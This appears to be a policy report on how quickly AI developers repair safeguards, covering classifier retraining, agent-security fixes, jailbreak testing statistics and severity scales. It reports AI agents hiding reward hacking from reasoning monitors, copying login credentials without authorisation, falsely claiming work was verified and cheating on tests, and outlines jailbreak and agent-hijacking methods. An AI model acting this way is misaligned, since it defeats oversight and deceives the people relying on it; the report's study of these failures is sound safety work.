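A training run at Google shows how a fix can appear to work while the model's behaviour gets worse. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The problem was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch this kind of cheating. In Google's run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

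During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who tracked only the words associated with cheating would have thought the penalty was working.

The last two figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and that shortcuts rose by the same 26% as suspicious features. By the end it would take 126, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while shortcuts visible in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80.

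A model can avoid this kind of penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. If the shortcut still earns a high score, training favours the second option, because the model then keeps the reward and avoids the penalty. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training strengthens whichever pattern scores better.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the grading did not take the reasoning into account. There, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The experiment was small and not part of training any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-scale run.

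A penalty can have a similar effect even when it is unrelated to cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks where cheating was possible. In some runs they added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Those models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The penalty did help somewhat, since models trained without it showed more bad behaviour outside the original tasks.

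A developer takes the same risk whenever it trains against a warning sign and then uses that sign to judge the repair. Google could detect the failure because it also examined the solutions. This independent check takes time, so a company trying to get a model back on sale has a reason to skip it. If it does, later problems may also take longer to find, because the model's reasoning is no longer a reliable way to detect them.

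## How fast developers change safeguards in service

Fix time is harder to measure for a model on sale than in an experiment, where the researchers decide when work on a repair begins. Outsiders need to know when the work began and when the fix was deployed, and companies often publish only one of these dates. Some announce a change before they deploy it. Most of the dated cases from 2025 and 2026 therefore give only an upper limit on fix time. The cases range from one business day to more than four months, depending largely on which safeguard the developer had to change.

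### The hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's 319-page system card disclosed a hidden safeguard. If a user asked for help developing a frontier model, such as building training infrastructure, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's list of methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, add a "steering vector" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retrain the model by adjusting only a few parameters. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

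AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included some former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually agree with the company. Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Its developer account, ClaudeDevs, announced that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about hacking and biology already did (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

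That announcement came less than two days after the launch, but deployment took longer. According to the post, the change would start "this week", with part of the version for programmers following a few days later. The government's order took Fable 5 offline on the evening of 12 June, so some customers may not have had the full change until July.

Anthropic could act quickly partly because it already had a visible fallback to copy. The harder work of making the safeguard robust came afterwards. ClaudeDevs explained that this work is necessary because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, and that it "takes time to get right". UK AISI had developed an attack in February that relies on such probing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how it works. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the system always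 refuses and adds random distortions until some get through. Using the share that get through as a score, the attacker then improves the attack text while removing the distortions, until the undistorted prompts get through too.

Such a score is much harder to obtain when users cannot see the limit. Once Anthropic made the limits visible, it expected to block more harmless requests until it had improved its classifiers. It settled the policy in two days but had not yet improved the classifiers.

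The same post said that Anthropic was tuning its biology and hacking classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. Understanding AI's reporter found that the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to the weaker model on 10 June, but got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Because Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, the change probably took two days at most. One question is weak evidence, though, and Anthropic could have produced the difference just by changing a threshold.

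### Repairs to OpenAI's agents

The quickest documented fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and browser for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two security flaws in it that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

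OpenAI did not describe the repair. Because the attack depended on a chain of weaknesses, fixing one ordinary software flaw may have stopped it without a change to any model. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, so this one-day repair is weak evidence of how quickly a developer can retrain a safeguard.

Outside researchers supplied the dates for two other repairs to OpenAI's agents. The security firm Zenity found that an attacker could run a hidden agent with access to services the victim had already connected and send it instructions by email. Zenity disclosed the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, according to SecurityWeek. On 4 August 2025, another security firm, Aurascape, reported a way to misuse the temporary virtual machines behind ChatGPT's agent mode. Aurascape said OpenAI confirmed the problem the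 same day and patched it within two weeks.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI in the summer of 2025 lasted much longer because it covered a whole set of safeguards. From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, the institute attacked OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and did not have to worry about a ban, so it could find flaws more efficiently than a real attacker.

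UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by re-engineering the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others with focused training for its classifiers. Some flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, so retraining a classifier would not have fixed them.

OpenAI did not date each repair, but the weekly meetings suggest that many took days or a few weeks. Strengthening the whole system took about three months. UK AISI could still find universal attacks near the end, but it needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finding one.

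### Narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's biology classifier too broad because its tests suggested the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote in August that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

The narrower classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, although staff could have kept working on the classifier. The rewrite itself took "several weeks", so 59 days is an upper limit on the time it required.

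Deciding what to allow was much of the difficulty. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocked every request about such work would block medical research, but one that allowed any request mentioning a medicine would be easy for attackers to fool. The classifier's new constitution therefore had to describe the permitted uses in detail. Since laboratory teams have retrained classifiers from very few examples, the drafting, consultation and testing probably took longer than the training, though Anthropic gave no breakdown of the time.

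In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%, so the new classifier would hand over about 15 requests for every 100 that the old one did. The company expected users to notice the difference mainly on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous material but published no rate of missed attacks for either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier is as hard to evade as the old one.

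The repair was also incomplete. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professionals could not yet use Fable 5 for biology research or drug development. Anthropic instead gives professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. By August, it had also replaced the fallback model, Opus 4.8, with the newer Opus 5. A better fallback makes each false positive less of a problem for the user, and Anthropic could provide one without retraining the classifier.

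### Monthly updates to ChatGPT's main model

Changing the main model does not always take months. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for everyday conversation, in May 2026 and again on 24 June, then replaced it with new versions of GPT-5.6 on 6 August. OpenAI's August system card reports how each version scored on deliberately difficult conversations when tested without the safeguards that surround the model in normal use. The figures below are the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's policies.

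| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |

The self-harm score rose by 11.5 points between the May and June updates, which were less than eight weeks apart. OpenAI can evidently improve some of the main model's answers within weeks. But the weakness was already present in GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 81.6% on the same test, and it persisted through three versions before the June update reduced it.

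The August model then lost more than half of that gain. It scored significantly worse than the June update on all three tests, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on an extra safeguard outside the model to block the most graphic material. A developer can fix a fault in one version of a model and partly lose the fix in the next, because each new version is trained differently.

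An update to the main model may also reach only some of its users. After 6 August, people who used GPT-5.6 through Codex or ChatGPT Work were still on the July versions.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Unauthorised actions by agents have persisted longer than bad answers in conversation. To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions, OpenAI selected coding sessions from its own staff's work and had both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue them from the same point. A monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system.

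OpenAI saw a similar increase in level 3 actions when its staff used Sol for real work, so the simulation alone does not explain the higher rate. In one session, when a job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine without the user's authorisation. In another, it edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not.

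Some related faults became rarer. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. In its hacking tests, UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples and 15% of GPT-5.5's. But METR detected so much cheating on its software tasks that it did not consider its time-horizon estimate for Sol reliable. Whether "deception" became less common from one model to the next depends on the setting testers use.

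OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before it had fixed the behaviour. It advised users to supervise the model's work on long coding tasks and said that reducing the behaviour was a major focus of its research "for future models". In September the same kind of persistence contributed to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, but the comparison does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6. By then the problem had lasted more than four months since OpenAI described it in June, and longer counting from GPT-5.5, which showed the behaviour at a lower rate.

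A developer can restrict what an agent can reach while still working on its behaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. These controls reduce the damage an agent can do but don't change how it tends to behave.

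### Fix times by layer

| Change | Layer | Start | End | Interval | Who supplied the dates | Government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent hijacking | Probably product software | CAISI's report, summer 2025 | OpenAI's fix | At most one business day | OpenAI | Government testers found the flaw; no known order |
| Hidden agents controlled by email | Agent product | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 4 days | SecurityWeek, on Zenity's finding | None known |
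| Misuse of virtual machines | Agent product | 4 August 2025 | By 18 August 2025 | At most 14 days | Aurascape | None known |
| Hidden limits on AI research | Response to flagged requests | 9 June 2026 | Announced late on 10 June | Under 2 days to the announcement; deployment undated | ClaudeDevs and reporters | None known; users objected |
| Fable 5's hacking classifier | Trained classifier | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | At most 18 days | Anthropic | Binding order |
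| Fable 5's biology classifier | Trained classifier | 9 June 2026 | 7 August 2026 | At most 59 days | Anthropic | None known |
| OpenAI's biology safeguards | Several layers | May 2025 | August 2025 | About 3 months for the whole programme | OpenAI | Voluntary government testing |
| ChatGPT's answers about self-harm | Main model | May 2026 update | 24 June 2026 update | Under 8 weeks between versions; start of work unknown | OpenAI | None known |
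| Unauthorised actions by agents | Main model | 26 June 2026 | Unresolved in November 2026 | More than 4 months | OpenAI | EU requests for information from October |

Anthropic retrained its hacking and biology classifiers in the summer of 2026, and the hacking classifier, which was under a government order, was ready sooner. This does not establish that the order made the work faster, because the two tasks differed. The hacking classifier had to stop one reported technique, and Anthropic accepted more false positives. The biology classifier had to allow many more requests while still catching dangerous ones, which is harder to do and to check. Several of the quickest changes in the table came without any known government pressure.

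### Whether fixes have become faster

The claim that developers now need days where they once needed months is partly a claim that fixes have become faster. The quickest fix in the table dates from 2025, a year before the government began to intervene in releases, so one-day product repairs are not new. Both dated classifier repairs come from 2026, so we would need dates for similar repairs from earlier years to show that they have sped up. The closest published version of the claim is Maginative's "hours, not weeks", which refers to editing a written policy, not retraining anything.

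Developers do not promise fixes within days. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks sets no deadline for a fix, and raters can increase the severity of a jailbreak that "will take a long time to patch". The company has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid. These measures could be as simple as a lower blocking threshold.

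How quickly governments expect safeguards to change can affect what they do. CNAS wrote that the June order came after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". Anthropic could have disabled access within hours, but it could not have trained and tested a new classifier in the 90 minutes that officials reportedly allowed. Officials who expect every safeguard to change as quickly as ordinary software may think a developer is refusing to act when it needs time for retraining.

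### Repairs that nobody dates

Developers have more reason to publicise quick fixes than slow ones. Flaws that they never fix have no end date, so they are left out of a table like the one above unless someone reports that they are still open. If a developer receives ten reports, fixes six of the flaws in three days each and still has the other four open after 200 days, the average time for completed fixes is three days, even though 40% of the flaws remain.

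A real report may belong in the second group. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The company may have fixed the flaw without telling him, in which case nobody outside xAI knows how long the fix took.

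Secrecy agreements hide other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay researchers to find jailbreaks that unlock help with biological and similar weapons, but require them to sign agreements covering their findings. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In his experience, the companies listen but decide for themselves when to update safeguards. Companies may also stay silent because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue.

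The researchers have an interest in the matter because they would benefit from better reporting channels. They also dispute Google's view that fixes need long-term effort, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. These methods have worked in experiments on classifiers, but Google could still be right about faults in the main model.

Zenity and Aurascape independently timed repairs to the software around an agent. For classifiers and main models, the start and end dates in the table come almost entirely from the companies that did the work, so the claim about days has little independent support in those cases.

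Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long each took to fix its models. It would follow the example of CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Some fix times may become public sooner. After the June order, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5. It requires no secrecy agreement, and researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. They will know when they reported a flaw and can test when it stops working, so they can estimate how long the fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the channel's openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons remains closed.

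## How long outside testers need to check a fix

A researcher who reports a jailbreak can check in minutes whether the same prompt still works. Checking that a fix also stops variations on that prompt takes much longer, because testers have to search hard for one that still works and fail to find it. After six hours of expert work in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test that version.

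Nothing required OpenAI to wait for the institute's check, so GPT-5.5 went on sale without it and the release was not delayed. In June, however, the Commerce Department kept Fable 5 off the market while CAISI tested the new classifier. The time needed for testing can determine the release date only if someone holds the release until the result is in. Otherwise, testers have only the time left before launch.

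### How long testers have had

Developers and testers have published some of these periods in system cards and reports. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them up to April 2026. An AI model did the research, and miclchen checked some of the entries. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
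|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
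| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Four private organisations | More than a month |

OpenAI's testing periods became much shorter after GPT-4. The company began recruiting outside experts seven months before that model's launch in March 2023, but by early 2025 METR had a version of GPT-4.5 for only a week. METR later got longer with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release. The comparison with GPT-4 is loose because GPT-4's testers looked for problems of any kind, while METR measures particular abilities.

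At the start of 2026, the shortest testing periods were for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a private safety lab, first received a version of the model twelve days before launch. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models says that, for most serious risks, at least 20 business days are appropriate for evaluating a whole model. Of the models in the table released since the start of 2025, only GPT-5.6 clearly met that standard, though GPT-5 came close. Rechecking one repaired classifier is a smaller job. CAISI tested both the old and the new Fable 5 safeguards within the 18 days of the export order.

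### Money, staff and access

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI can borrow specialists from other departments, but it has lost staff and has no permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

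The administration has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money.

UK AISI has the larger budget but has been losing access to models. In September Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If that continues, one of the most experienced government teams will have no part in checking fixes before release.

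The National Security Agency has far more resources than either. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and personnel to attack the best models in tests. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, though few of them can be testing AI. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme.

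VandeHei also reports that the agency occasionally delays unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". This would be strong evidence that officials control release timing, and it would mean that only some interventions are publicly known. But VandeHei does not name the models, date the delays or say whether any safeguard improved. The delays may have included both testing and waiting for a decision.

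The hacking tests under the June executive order also don't show whether a repair works, because they measure how well a model can hack. A model might be excellent at hacking and still have excellent safeguards. Officials can use these tests to decide which models need strong protection, but they need another test to find out whether a new classifier provides it.

Private testers often get deep access on restrictive terms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a secrecy agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent four weeks assessing the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that no company had removed information important to the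 report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centres partly because they do not depend on developers' money.

Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues that AI capabilities are growing quickly but the capacity to check them is not. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for public, standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. Such checks already work well for mathematics, where a computer can confirm each step of a proof. They would be harder to apply to jailbreaks, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Testers mostly have to attack the safeguard and judge it by how often their attacks fail.

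### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks all of *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who see no bypasses can find the highest failure rate that is still plausible by setting this chance to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, or roughly 3/*n*

If 300 attempts produce no bypasses, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attempts with no bypasses.

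| Attempts | Bypasses | Failure rates consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Up to about 3% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to about 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | Up to about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0 | Up to about 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 8 | About 0.35% to 1.6% |

The safeguard in the last row blocked 99.2% of the attempts, but the true figure could be as low as 98.4%, so the test does not justify a developer's claim that it blocks "over 99%" of attacks. A test of 1,000 attempts supports that claim only if there are four bypasses or fewer. A safeguard that really blocks 99.2% of attacks would get a result that good only about one time in ten. Its developer would need roughly 14,000 attempts to have an 80% chance of showing that it blocks over 99%.

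Anthropic says its June classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't say how many attempts it tested or how many got through. Finding no bypasses in 300 attempts would be enough to support the claim for that technique, but finding none in 100 would not.

A computer can quickly make thousands of attempts to get past a fix, so the number of attempts need not delay a repair by much. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used hundreds of thousands of automated attacks covering 7,826 harmful requests, and had three AI judges vote on every apparent success. Skilled human testers are scarcer than computing power, and their work is measured in hours rather than attempts.

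In a study by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers needed 27 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's older classifiers. Suppose a new safeguard is equally weak and successes come at random at the same average rate. In three eight-hour days, the length of UK AISI's access to Opus 4.6, one attacker would have a 41% chance of finding nothing. After ten such days, the chance would fall to 5%. Four attackers who don't duplicate one another's work could reduce it to 3% in three days, so extra staff can make up for a short testing period.

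By the same arithmetic, better safeguards take longer to verify. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak takes at least a given number of hours to find on average, testers have to search for three times that long without finding one. If a repair is supposed to raise the average from 27 hours to 270, checking it takes about 810 hours, or four weeks for a team of five. Retraining a classifier to be ten times better does not take ten times as long, which is another reason to expect testing to take up a growing share of each delay.

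### Attackers who learn

These calculations assume that one attempt has no bearing on the next. That is often false even in an automated test. Suppose testers try ten strategies and reword each one 30 times, and the safeguard blocks all 300 attempts. If every version of a strategy succeeds or fails together, they have really made ten observations, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. Statisticians can allow for partial dependence by replacing the number of attempts with a smaller, effective number:

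effective attempts = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each strategy, and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With *r* at 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 19 independent ones, and the limit is about 14% instead of 1%. Testers normally estimate *r* from the pattern of successes and failures, but they have to guess it when the safeguard blocks every attempt, because there is then no pattern to use.

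Results also cluster in tests of agents. In the UK AISI test that eWeek describes, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs. Treating the 19 actions as independent events would make the evidence look more precise than it is. Counting by run, about 8% had at least one unauthorised action, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 15%.

A skilled attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt. Government testers have automated this, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Their system refined a weak jailbreak until it became universal. The chance of success rose as the system went on, so a long run of early failures would have been poor evidence that later attempts would fail. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also found that most successes came from attacks that adapted, while the models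 blocked nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way.

A larger sample does not correct for this, because the bound covers only the kinds of attack that testers tried. Attackers also do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 works every time, the safeguard fails on 0.01% of randomly chosen prompts, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

Even a low failure rate may offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by a company that specialises in attacking AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds. The chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against the first model and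 95% against the second. Account monitoring should reduce those chances, because 50 requests about chemical weapons are much easier to notice than one.

The amount an attacker must spend to find a reliable jailbreak might be a more useful measure, because it takes learning into account. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applied this measure to four models under the same conditions, using jailbreak attempts that sought help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. The testers found reliable jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI ran the test in July, after Anthropic had installed the new classifier, so the result is some independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards work. It does not isolate the effect of the June repair, because FAR.AI did not run the same attacks on the old version.

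### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

Once testers find a bypass, someone has to decide how serious it is. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) notes that the scale follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws.

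Raters score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn of it. Raters add the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

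Two invented cases show how the scale works.

| Axis | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak does | Gets a model to point out simple flaws in web forms | Gets a model to find unknown flaws in major software and write working attacks |
| Capability gain | None, because free scanners find the same flaws | Highest score, because no other available tool can do this |
| Breadth | Works on several common types of flaw | Works on many kinds of software and attack |
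| Ease of weaponisation | One simple prompt | One simple prompt |
| Discoverability | Already on a public forum | Already on a public forum |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The mild case is easy to find and use, but it gets the lowest level because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. The severe case gets the highest score on every axis. If only one trusted researcher knew the technique, its discoverability score would be zero and its total would be lower. Raters could still raise the level, for example if the jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may never go below the level the scores produce.

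Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

A moving baseline makes sense for judging what one jailbreak adds. But as models in general become more dangerous, each new jailbreak may add less and score lower, even though attackers as a whole can do more harm. One developer's weak safeguards can also lower the scores of jailbreaks in other companies' models. For example, if anyone can break Grok 4.5 for $300, raters might count what the broken model can do as already available.

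Adding the scores can also rank a technique that gives slight help above one that gives expert help. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A well-known prompt that gives novices slight help with many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, laborious technique that gives expert help with just as many tasks might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 0 = 9. A criminal gang might prefer the first, but a foreign intelligence service has the time and skill to use the second. Raters can correct for this by raising a level, but the result then depends more on their judgement than on the scores.

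The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating in November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating is based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are similar to the first three of Anthropic's axes. Developers seem to be converging on what makes a jailbreak serious, but governments do not have to follow an industry rating.

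### Whether a score could trigger an intervention

A shared scale would have narrowed the June argument over Fable 5 to something testers could check. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, as its evidence indicated, the jailbreak added no capability and rated CJS-0. Officials could have disputed this by running a harder comparison, like the one thezvi proposed. Anthropic would still have had a stake in the answer, and it also wrote the scale.

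Testers need time to score a jailbreak. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with as many as eight other models, whereas officials acted within a day of Amazon's call. A government could restrict a model for a few days while independent testers score the jailbreak, then let the restriction lapse if the score is below a published level. Anthropic's draft doesn't specify a level at which officials should act. To set one, officials would also have to consider how many people have access to the model, whether a temporary block is available, and how much defenders would lose if the model were withdrawn.

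The scale covers only hacking, so it would not have helped OpenAI or the government decide how to handle GPT-6.1 Astra, whose problem was its own persistence, or a jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would have the government grade models instead of jailbreaks. Federal agencies would set hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modeled on nuclear facility categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance.

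Under such a system, a developer would know before launch what its safeguards had to withstand. Officials would still need a scale like Anthropic's to rate new jailbreaks, because a hazard level describes how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, not how much a jailbreak weakens them. The examiners would also face the same statistical limits as today's testers. If a safeguard had to resist skilled attackers for 270 hours on average, for example, they would need about 810 hours of unsuccessful attacks each time they confirmed this from scratch.

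## Evidence from drug and medical device regulation

Only a handful of AI releases have waited for government officials, too few to separate the effect of the wait from other factors at the companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs and medical devices before sale for decades, so researchers can compare hundreds of its decisions. Its record shows what can happen when reviewers face a fixed deadline, and how an approval rule can affect updates to products already on sale.

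### Drug approvals just before a deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. That year Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines of 6 months for priority drugs and 12 months (later 10) for most others. If it missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

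Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied whether the deadlines had also made some decisions worse. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They put the risk that a drug, once on sale, would be withdrawn for safety reasons or get a new black-box warning (the strongest warning a label can carry) at 14% for the near-deadline drugs and 3% for the rest.

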